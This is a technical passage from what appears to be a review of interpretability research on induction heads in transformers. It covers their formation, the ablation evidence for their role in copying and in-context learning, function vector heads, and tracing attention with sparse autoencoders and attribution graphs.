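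A simple calculation suggests one reason for the plateau. Let a be the strength of the mark that the previous-token head leaves, and b the strength with which the induction head reads it. The match score is then proportional to ab. Strengthening either head helps only in proportion to the strength of the other, so early in training

$$\frac{da}{dt} = g\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = g\,a$$

for some constant g. If both start at 0.01, both grow exponentially. In the first half of the time they need to reach 1, the product ab rises only from 0.0001 to 0.01, which would be invisible in the loss. In the second half it rises from 0.01 to 1. A steady process can therefore look like a sudden event.

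Gonon and colleagues' theorem about attention concentrating on the match assumes that the previous-token head is finished and that only the matrix the second head uses to compare vectors is trained, so it does not cover this stage. Under the theorem's conditions, this matrix grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time, which describes how a circuit sharpens after it has started to work. Gonon and colleagues leave the sharp drop in deeper transformers as an open question.

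Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study the other head in the induction circuit, the previous-token head. Their model is a single, infinitely wide attention layer that must output the previous token at each position in a sequence of random tokens. They use Bayesian statistics to find the most probable attention pattern after P training sequences, rather than following training step by step.

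By symmetry, the problem reduces to a choice between uniform attention and attention to the previous token. Let β be the amount by which the previous token's score exceeds the others, and let T be the sequence length. The previous token's attention weight depends on β and T in the same way as an induction head's attention to a match does.

In the theory, the most probable attention pattern minimizes the sum of a penalty on large weights, which grows as β², and the error on the training sequences, which counts for more as P increases. With T = 25, raising β from 0 to 1 raises the attention only from 0.04 to 0.10, so the error barely falls. At β = 3 the attention is 0.46. The sum can therefore have two minima, one near uniform attention and one near copying. As P increases, the minimum near copying becomes the lower one, and the most probable pattern jumps to it in a first-order phase transition.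 For long sequences, the amount of data needed for this jump is roughly proportional to T(ln T)².

Without the softmax, the theory instead predicts that the layer first learns to attend to all positions equally, then shifts gradually towards the previous token as the data increase. Lavie and colleagues checked both predictions on small networks, some with a vocabulary of five tokens. They trained the networks with Adam and also sampled weights from the distribution that the theory describes. Both methods gave a jump at about 300 training sequences with softmax, close to the predicted point, and the gradual shift without it.

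The jump occurs as the amount of training data changes, with a separate network trained for each amount. In a language model's training run, by contrast, the amount of data and the number of updates increase together. The theory also covers only the previous-token head, and its networks receive the correct earlier token as a training target, which language models do not. The theory gives a good reason to expect softmax attention to switch patterns abruptly, but it does not derive when the phase change occurs in a language model.

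Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying appears without any warning signal, so nobody could foresee it by watching the model. This is compatible with the law of Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts the timing from the training settings, without measuring the model.

### Models with copying built in

Training produces induction heads because they lower the loss. If another part of the model could copy, induction heads should be less useful. Copy-Paste Language Models, which Godey and Artzi introduced in October 2026, provide a way to test this idea.

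These models have the usual output layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. They also have a copying component, which compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and assigns probabilities to the tokens found there. The final prediction is a mixture:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\,p_{LM}(v) + \lambda\,p_{copy}(v)$$

The model computes a new λ at each position and can set it close to zero when there is nothing useful to copy. For example, if the output layer gives B a probability of 0.1, the copying component gives it 0.8, and λ is 0.5, then B's final probability is 0.45. The model learns when to copy through training on ordinary next-token prediction.

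In the earlier comparison, the models with this component copied better than ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, even though they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Godey and Artzi conclude that the component takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads.

The component does much the same job as an induction head. To predict B after A B … A, it must point to the earlier B, so the layers below must still provide the information that A came before that B. This may be why some of the circuit remains.

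Godey and Artzi also argue that the usual output layer makes copying hard to learn. During training, the error signal for tens of thousands of vocabulary entries has to pass through far fewer dimensions. In their models with 135 million parameters, over 99% of the signal's size was lost. The copying component has one score per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary entry, and it kept up to 85% of it at early positions.

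Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers stopped the component's error signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 entries, did not benefit from the component. However, both experiments measured the quality of the models, not their induction heads. The head counts come from finished models, so they do not show whether the remaining four heads form earlier or later than in an ordinary model.

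## Testing whether induction heads cause copying and in-context learning

Induction heads form at about the same time in training as models become much better at using earlier text. The heads may cause that improvement, or some other change in the model may cause both. Researchers test this by removing the heads from a trained model, or by changing the architecture or training text so that the heads form at a different time or in different numbers.

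### Three claims and their measures

Three separate claims are at stake, and each has its own measure:

| Claim | What induction heads are supposed to cause | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model repeats earlier text | Loss or accuracy on the second copy of a random sequence |
| Loss | Later tokens are easier to predict than early ones | Loss on the 50th token minus loss on the 500th |
| Few-shot | The model learns a task from examples in the prompt | Accuracy on a new question after several examples |

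Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean both the fall in loss and few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues chose to measure the fall in loss because it doesn't depend on which tasks are selected. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call that measure the token-loss difference and use "in-context learning" only for few-shot accuracy.

A head that only copies tokens could lower the loss on a long article by repeating names, yet fail at a few-shot task. For example, if the prompt is "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the head cannot supply the right answer, "small", because that word does not appear in the prompt.

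The token-loss difference can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.4 on the 50th token and 3.0 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with ordinary grammar might raise the losses to 4.0 and 3.4, because the longer context makes up for some of the damage at the later token. The difference would grow to 0.6, although both predictions are worse. Olsson and colleagues saw this pattern in their small attention-only models, where removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Reporting both losses along with the difference is therefore useful.

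### What to put in a head's place

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and a later MLP relies on it as a constant. Replacing the output with zero gives the MLP an input unlike any it received in training, so the model may perform worse for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Replacing the output with its average, 5, avoids this problem and removes only the variation between inputs.

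A third option is to resample, which means replacing the head's output with its output on a different text. The values stay realistic but carry the wrong information. A copying head, for example, would promote a token from the other text, so the model may do worse than if the head had written nothing useful.

Yin and Steinhardt replaced each ablated head's output with its average over their few-shot tasks. They reached the same conclusions when they replaced it with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

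The researcher also has to decide whether later heads may change where they attend. Olsson and colleagues describe a full ablation, in which they set the head's output to zero and let everything after it change, and a pattern-preserving ablation, in which they run the model twice. They record all attention patterns in the first run, then set the head's output to zero in the second and force every head to use its recorded pattern. In a model without MLPs, ignoring the rescaling in layer normalisation, this subtracts from the logits every term that passes through the ablated head, so the result is easy to interpret.

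Freezing the attention patterns works for testing an induction head, which mainly writes to the output, but not for testing a previous-token head, whose role in the circuit is to change where the induction head attends. The recorded patterns still contain that effect, so the previous-token head could look unimportant even if the circuit cannot work without it.

Removing any head may damage a model, so a study needs to compare removing induction heads with removing the same number of random heads, preferably from similar layers, since some layers may be more sensitive than others. In one version of their control, Yin and Steinhardt drew the random heads from particular layers.

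### Heads that cover for one another

Removing one head at a time can understate what a group of heads does. In the earlier example of the induction circuit, one head raised the logit of B by 3.9 in a vocabulary of four tokens. Suppose a model has two such heads and nothing else affects the logits:

| Heads left | Probability of B | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| One | 0.943 | 0.059 |
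| None | 0.250 | 1.386 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.058, while removing both raises it by 1.385. Adding the two separate effects therefore misses more than 90% of their combined effect. This can happen even if neither head's output changes when the other is removed, because one head is enough to bring the softmax close to its maximum.

Other components may also behave differently after an ablation. A later head might attend more strongly to B, or a head that usually cancels part of the copying signal might write less. Freezing the attention patterns prevents the change in attention but not every change in what later components write. Olsson and colleagues add that layer normalisation can hide a head's importance by rescaling what remains, and that an MLP may rely on two heads but still work reasonably well with one.

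A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing. Removing groups of similar heads reduces the problem but also damages more of the model. None of the ablation studies below measures how much the remaining components compensate.

### Copying repeated text

Researchers define induction heads by their copying, so it would be surprising if the heads contributed nothing to it. Experiments still need to test how much the model depends on them.

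Saldaña Ulloa tested this in eight small models, replacing the output of the head with the highest prefix-matching score by zero. He compared the damage to a synthetic copying score with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads, and with the damage from removing the MLP in the same layer. In the table, positive numbers mean worse copying. The last column gives the distance between the top head's effect and the average for random heads, in standard deviations:

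| Model | Top head removed | Same layer's MLP removed | Top head against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The top head stood out from random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and, less clearly, Pythia-410M. In all three models, removing it did more damage than removing the MLP. All three results have a p-value of 1/25, or 0.04, the smallest possible with 24 random heads. The distances in the table show how much stronger the evidence is for OPT-125M than for Pythia-410M, which the identical p-values don't.

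Saldaña Ulloa highlights Pythia-70M, where removing the MLP hurt copying more than removing the head did (2.16 against 1.41). This is a poor example of an MLP mattering as much as an induction head, because the head's effect in that model was within the normal range for random heads. An MLP is also much larger than a single head, and the experiment has no random MLPs for comparison. The result shows that copying in this small model is easy to disrupt, not that the MLP copies anything. It does support his modest conclusion that attention does not clearly matter more than the MLPs.

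Even where the top head stood out, most of the copying remained after it was removed. Removing it worsened the copying score by about 9% in Pythia-160M, about 4% in OPT-125M, and less than 1% in Pythia-410M. Other heads may do the rest of the copying, or may take over when the top one is missing. Removing the induction heads together would help show how much copying depends on the group.

A further test on Pythia-160M suggests that removing the top induction head impairs copying without impairing everything the model does. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much worse the model was at predicting illegal letter strings than real words. Removing the head changed this gap by only about 1%.

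Copying can also have a different cause in a different architecture. Godey and Artzi's models, which have a built-in copying component, repeat random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, usually with just one strong induction head.

### Six arguments about the fall in loss

The best-known case for induction heads comes from Olsson and colleagues, who gave six arguments that the heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, as measured by loss, in transformers of any size.

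They began with timing and found that more than 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the phase change, when induction heads form. But they point out that something else could explain both. For example, the model might at that moment learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible. The match in timing is also weaker evidence for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved copies from the whole of training.

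Their second argument comes from changing the architecture. One-layer models developed in-context learning once each key was a mixture of the current and previous positions' keys. Two-layer models with this change developed it earlier than ordinary ones, and the improvement came at the same time as the induction heads. If the heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have stayed at the usual time. This is better evidence than timing alone because the researchers intervened and predicted the result. But the altered keys might help in other ways, and the experiment covered only models with one or two layers.

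The third argument is direct ablation. The researchers ablated single heads more than 50,000 times across their small models and many saved copies, using frozen attention patterns and 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. In the small attention-only models, almost all the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. The results were less clear in models with MLPs. One six-layer model had an induction head whose removal changed this difference in the opposite direction.

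The researchers did not run ablations on the large models because they would have required too much computation. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test takes more computation, so the researchers estimate that the total grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10,000 times as much computation.

The remaining arguments are less direct. Some induction heads in large models also match translated words or abstract patterns, so they could contribute to more than literal copying. The head that matched translations had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, so it is a less typical induction head than its attention pattern suggests. The fifth argument is that the known mechanism must help whenever text repeats, but this doesn't show how much of in-context learning it explains. The sixth is that small and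 large models have similar training curves, so the same mechanism may operate in both.

Olsson and colleagues rated each argument twice, for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
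| Changed architecture | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Ablation | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | No evidence |
| Abstract behaviour | No rating | No rating | Plausibility only |
| Known mechanism | Strong / weak | Strong / no rating | Medium / no rating |
| Similarity across sizes | No rating | No rating | Analogy only |

For large models, the "medium" rating on the stronger claim is based only on evidence about timing. The researchers note that another explanation would fit the same data. Larger models have more heads, so they have room for other kinds of cross-layer circuits. These might form at the same time as induction heads and together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

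The token-loss difference may also be the same for models that work differently. It stays near 0.4 nats across model sizes because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, they improve by about as much as small models, but from a lower loss, where further improvement is probably harder.

A replication published with the paper gives a more detailed test of the mechanism. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had replaced the attention of individual heads in two-layer models with an idealised version. They measured how much of the head's benefit survived:

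$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{ablated} - L_{idealised}}{L_{ablated} - L_{original}}$$

If removing a head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.20, and the idealised version gives 3.07, the share recovered is 0.13/0.20, or 65%.

For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the benefit of the head's attention pattern. For the induction head, attending only to exact single-token matches and the start of the text recovered about 65%, and including two-token matches added another 10%. The simple account therefore explains the previous-token head almost completely, but leaves about a quarter of the benefit unexplained for the induction head, even in a very small model.

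### Function vector heads and few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, which was not measured in these ablations. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt.

They scored induction heads by the usual repeated-token test, averaged over 1,000 sequences. To score function vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples each and recorded a head's average output $\bar a^t$ for every task t. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. For instance, "hot: cold, tall: short" might become "hot: short, tall: cold". The score is the improvement in the model's output for the right answer y when the head's average output from the intact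 prompts replaces its output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A head with a high score can partly restore the model's performance on a task when the prompt contains no useful examples. As a check, the researchers summed the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the result into the model as it processed shuffled prompts. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

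Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores are related. In most models, function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score.

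Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20% of the heads in each model and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to choose the heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones.

They then repeated the experiment but spared any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads was about as harmful as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads remained very harmful. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and the largest ablation removes about 205. Sparing those 20 prevented most of the extra harm from removing induction heads. Much of the damage that earlier studies attributed to induction heads may therefore have come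 from removing a few heads that do both jobs. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects.

The few-shot test probably favors function vector heads, even with new tasks, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. This could exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of head, but it does not explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

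On the token-loss difference, by contrast, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no clear effect beyond that of removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the strong ablation results of Olsson and colleagues in small models, but the two experiments are hard to compare directly. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time with attention patterns frozen, and their strongest results came from models without MLPs.

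Function vector heads also cannot explain all of the few-shot learning that develops during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared only around update 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens).

Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a better one. Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction alongside other work, which would make their attention on random tokens less focused. Removing function vector heads with low induction scores also harms performance a lot, which is evidence against this second explanation.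 But ablating heads in a trained model cannot show whether it needed induction heads during training.

### Adding copying practice to the training text

If stronger induction heads led to better few-shot learning, giving a model extra practice at copying might help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this idea with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, they compared four training regimes:

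- natural text only
- natural text with forward copies, in which 20 random tokens appear twice in the same order
- natural text with backward copies, in which the second appearance is reversed
- natural text with an even mixture of forward and backward copies

At the start of training, a copying snippet preceded about half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All four regimes used the same number of updates and the same sequence length, and therefore the same amount of compute.

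The extra practice at copying did not reliably improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best of the three copying regimes was within 0.3 points of natural text at every size. On 19 tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, the regimes were similar at the two smaller sizes, but natural text was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. Models trained on the copying regimes also predicted ordinary text less well at every size, with a perplexity of 14.9 at 1 billion parameters, compared with 14.1 for natural text.

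According to the abstract, the copying snippets reliably increased induction activity, but the detailed results support this only for the smaller models, where induction heads appeared in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. In the models with 0.13 billion parameters, five of the selected heads had positive induction scores under the mixed regime, compared with three under natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 such heads, while the forward-copying model had six.

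To see which models relied on the heads, Sabry and Belz removed those with the highest induction scores in each layer and, separately, the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in few-shot performance on the 19 tasks, first for induction heads and then for random heads:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
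| Forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Backward copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Mixture | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every size, the model trained on natural text lost the most performance when the researchers removed its induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that a training method can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. They suggest that early copying practice may create several heads that can substitute for one another, but they did not test this.

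The principle is sound, but these numbers give it only modest support. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the natural-text model's performance by 10.4 points more than removing random heads did, a smaller difference than for the forward-copying model (14.1) or the mixed one (12.5). At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had both the most induction heads and the greatest dependence on them, so head count and dependence did not diverge. They diverge most clearly at 0.13 billion parameters, but there removing random heads *improved* the natural-text model's performance by 17%, which suggests that the measurement is very noisy.

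The selection rule takes the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. No layer has more than 24 heads, so the rule always selects one head per layer, even when the layer contains no induction head. In the smallest natural-text model, only three of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score.

Induction heads nevertheless mattered more than random ones for few-shot tasks in all 12 comparisons, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. One likely reason is that Sabry and Belz did not spare heads with high function vector scores, so some of the damage may come from those. Their models may also have relied on induction because they had not trained long enough to develop function vector heads. The largest ones saw about 20 billion tokens, while function vector heads in Pythia appeared after about 34 billion, although these counts may not be comparable because the two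 studies used different batch sizes.

### Removing the incentive to copy

A more direct way to test whether models must first learn induction to develop in-context learning is to train a model without rewarding induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a method called HAPAX, which trains the model on ordinary text but ignores the loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier match.

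In "the cat sat the cat ran", for example, training ignores the second "cat", because "cat" also followed the first "the". It still counts the second "the", because although "the" appeared earlier, it did not follow "sat" there. It also counts "ran", because copying would wrongly predict "sat".

The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on 41.7 billion tokens from the same dataset, one in the usual way and one with HAPAX, which excluded 13.2 billion of these tokens (31.7%) from the loss. If few-shot learning develops in the HAPAX model while its induction heads stay weak, strong induction heads are not necessary for it. If few-shot learning suffers, the result is harder to interpret, because the model has also learned from almost a third fewer predictions. A control model that excludes the same number of randomly chosen tokens from the loss would show whether the decline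 comes from weaker induction heads or from fewer predictions.

HAPAX does not penalize copying, so a model might still learn it as a by-product. The comparison is informative only if the researchers confirm that copying has weakened. The main models also use only one random seed per method, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that induction heads, as a group, cause copying. Their outputs directly promote the repeated token, and in some models removing a single induction head damages copying far more than removing a random head. The evidence does not support the claim that a model depends on any one induction head, because removing the strongest one left copying nearly intact in most of the models tested.

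The claim that induction heads account for most of the fall in loss holds for small attention-only models, where ablation, a change of architecture and an analysis of the weights all support it. In larger models, induction heads probably contribute to the fall, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it.

The usual claim that induction heads cause few-shot learning fails in trained models with more than a billion parameters. In these models, function vector heads matter much more, and induction heads that aren't also function vector heads matter about as little as random heads. Induction heads could still help models learn to use few-shot examples during training, but only training experiments can test this.

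## Tracing in-context copying through superposed features

In the induction circuit for A B C D A, each token had a direction at right angles to the others. In superposition, the vectors that the previous-token head writes may overlap.

### The example with overlapping marks

As in the original example, the numbers here are invented. The query from the last A still scores 5 against the mark at B's position, but overlap now gives each of the four other positions a score of 1 instead of 0. The attention to B is then

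$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4e^1} = \frac{148.4}{159.3} = 0.93$$

instead of 0.97, and B's final probability falls only from 0.94 to 0.93. But in a text of 100 positions, the same overlap cuts the attention from 0.60 to 0.36.

Real overlaps would differ in size and sign. If a head compares random directions in 64 dimensions, their cosines are typically about ±1/8, so a match score of β comes with stray scores of about ±β/8. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so the positive ones add more weight than the negative ones remove. The average exponentiated score of a wrong position rises from 1 to about $e^{\beta^2/128}$. For 2,048 positions and a match score of 11.1, this average is 2.6, and attention to the match falls from 0.97 to about 0.93. Increasing β sharpens attention less than before because it also enlarges the stray scores.

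Overlap affects the copying step too. If the output directions of B and an unrelated token have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.2, raising B's logit by 3.7 also raises the other token's logit by about 0.7.

### Splitting what the heads write

To see which features a trained head copies, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers instead of on MLPs or the residual stream. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector z, before $W_O$ projects it back to the stream. The decoder direction $d_i$ of each latent therefore consists of one slice per head, and the share of head k in latent i is

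$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a latent's slices in a three-head layer have lengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first head's share is 60%. This share depends only on the weights. For a particular input, the researchers split the latent's value before the ReLU into one term per head, $w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$, where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row. If the attention pattern is held fixed, each term can be split further into contributions from earlier tokens.

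Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of latents that each indicate that a particular token should come next by induction. One, in the two-layer model GELU-2L, activates on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a "blackboard", and it promotes "board". It activated strongly almost only on repetitions of this kind. In a million tokens, it did not activate in 68 cases that fitted the pattern. They checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another token was more likely to come next.

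Hundreds of latents may represent fewer than hundreds of mechanisms. Each latent writes in a single direction, while a head's OV circuit can write in as many directions as the head has dimensions. An SAE therefore has to split one general copying operation into many latents, such as one for "board" and another for "Sally". Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *HeadVis*, of both attention SAEs and two methods that replace the attention layer itself.

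One of these is the multi-token transcoder. As an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, explains, it computes latents at each source position and then moves them with a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. If $c_{i,h}$ is the weight of head h for latent i, the latent's own pattern is

$$A^{(i)}_{t,s} = \sum_h c_{i,h}\, A^h_{t,s}$$

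A single latent can thus draw on several heads, but the method reuses those heads' attention patterns unchanged. The other replacement, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), learns new query and key weights that groups of latents share. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, so the model's graphs contain sparse units for both attention and MLPs.

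### Splitting the reasons for attending

A head's score before the softmax depends on two stream vectors, so a researcher who can write each vector as a sum of latents can also write the score as a sum. With $a_i(t)$ for the value of latent i at position t, $v_i$ for its decoder direction and $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\; v_i^\top W v_j \;+\; \text{terms from biases and SAE errors}$$

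In the overlap example, the pair "current token is A" and "previous token was A" contributes 5 to B's position. The pair "current token is A" and "previous token was C" contributes 1 to D's position. The sum lists the match and the interference as separate terms.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". The computation has the two steps of the induction circuit. Some heads attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and copy information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally".

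But both steps use more than token identity and position. The scores in the first step come mostly from pairing latents for first names with latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so these heads attend from first names to titles, at least in this sentence. In the second step, the heads attend more strongly to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the latents for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", only in these heads' key computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

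This intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Evidently, other heads start attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stop. This compensation can make ablating a single head seem to have little effect.

In a second sentence, about "Aunt Mary Sue", a head's attention score has two main sources. When the head attends from the second "Mary", a latent for "Mary" pairs with a latent for the token after "Mary", and latents for names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. Each pair raises the score by itself, and the cross terms contribute little.

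Luger and colleagues used the same decomposition on heads that match by similarity. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line of verse. The feature pair that contributes most to the attention score matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. On the output side, the head copies as usual, mapping "the current token is a line break" to "say a line break". This example supports Olsson and colleagues' guess that such heads apply the usual circuit to more abstract features, though it covers only one head on one passage.

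The softmax makes attention to one position depend on the scores at all the others, so explaining a single score does not fully explain the attention pattern. A head may attend to "Sally" because the other names score badly, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the terms responsible for those low scores. They also left out the effect of position, which should matter when a text names two aunts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes another method that splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into low-rank parts, some corresponding to semantic categories.

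### One head with several jobs, one job in several heads

Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents with the largest share in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The estimate is rough because it relies on human judgement and on the SAEs having found the right latents. An ablation supports the claim that one head in layer 10 does more than one task. Removing that head affected the loss more than removing any other head in the layer, both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

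Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three jobs: it connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of a long word, and connects a line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. A head can do several jobs without superposition because it can write their results in different directions, which later components can distinguish, whereas a neuron writes in only one direction.

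Heads that seem to do the same job may also differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues found that the top latents of head 5.1 mostly involved repetitions of two or more tokens. To check this without SAEs, they measured both heads' prefix-matching scores on random tokens. The score of head 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the repeated prefix had at least two tokens, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one. The researchers then replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens in natural text. The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

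Induction heads also write information other than the token to copy. In the "Mary" and "John" task, latents in layer 5 suggested that these heads encode whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the attention layers that contain induction heads with outputs from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with new names and positions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Outputs from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

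None of this shows that attention superposition occurs, where we can understand a behaviour only by looking at several heads together. Luger and colleagues suspect that it does, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Attribution graphs

A transcoder makes the path through an MLP easier to follow by replacing the MLP's output with a sum over latents. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, write it as

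$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent i and $d_i$ its decoder direction. An attribution graph has these latents as nodes, and each edge gives the contribution of one latent to a later one. For a latent i at position s and a later latent j at position t with encoder row $e_j$, the contribution through one attention layer is

$$f_i\; e_j^\top \Big(\sum_h A^h_{t,s}\, W_O^h W_V^h\Big) d_i$$

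*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that the paths through OV circuits and transcoders are exactly linear when the attention patterns and the rescaling in layer normalisation are frozen.

In the original A B C D A example, suppose a latent for B has value 1 and the OV circuit turns it into 4 units of B's logit. With attention of 0.974, the edge has a strength of 3.90. The graph correctly traces the prediction to the earlier B, but it treats the attention as fixed, so it doesn't show why the head attended there. The "Aunt Sally" example had the same problem. Its first attribution graph showed a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but not the search for an aunt's name.

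Kamath and colleagues therefore record how much each head contributes to an edge, then break down the important heads' scores by pairs of latents. This is difficult in transcoder graphs, because an edge across several layers can pass through many chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing SAE latents after every layer. However, this makes the contributions through MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only for the input under study.

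Transcoders also leave errors, the part of the original output that they fail to reproduce. Goodfire, an interpretability company, distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoders' outputs, from a local one, which adds the errors back for a given input. The graph represents these errors as nodes with outgoing edges but no explained inputs, so tracing stops there. When Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises the right answer to a multiple-choice question, error nodes hid much of the information arriving from other tokens.

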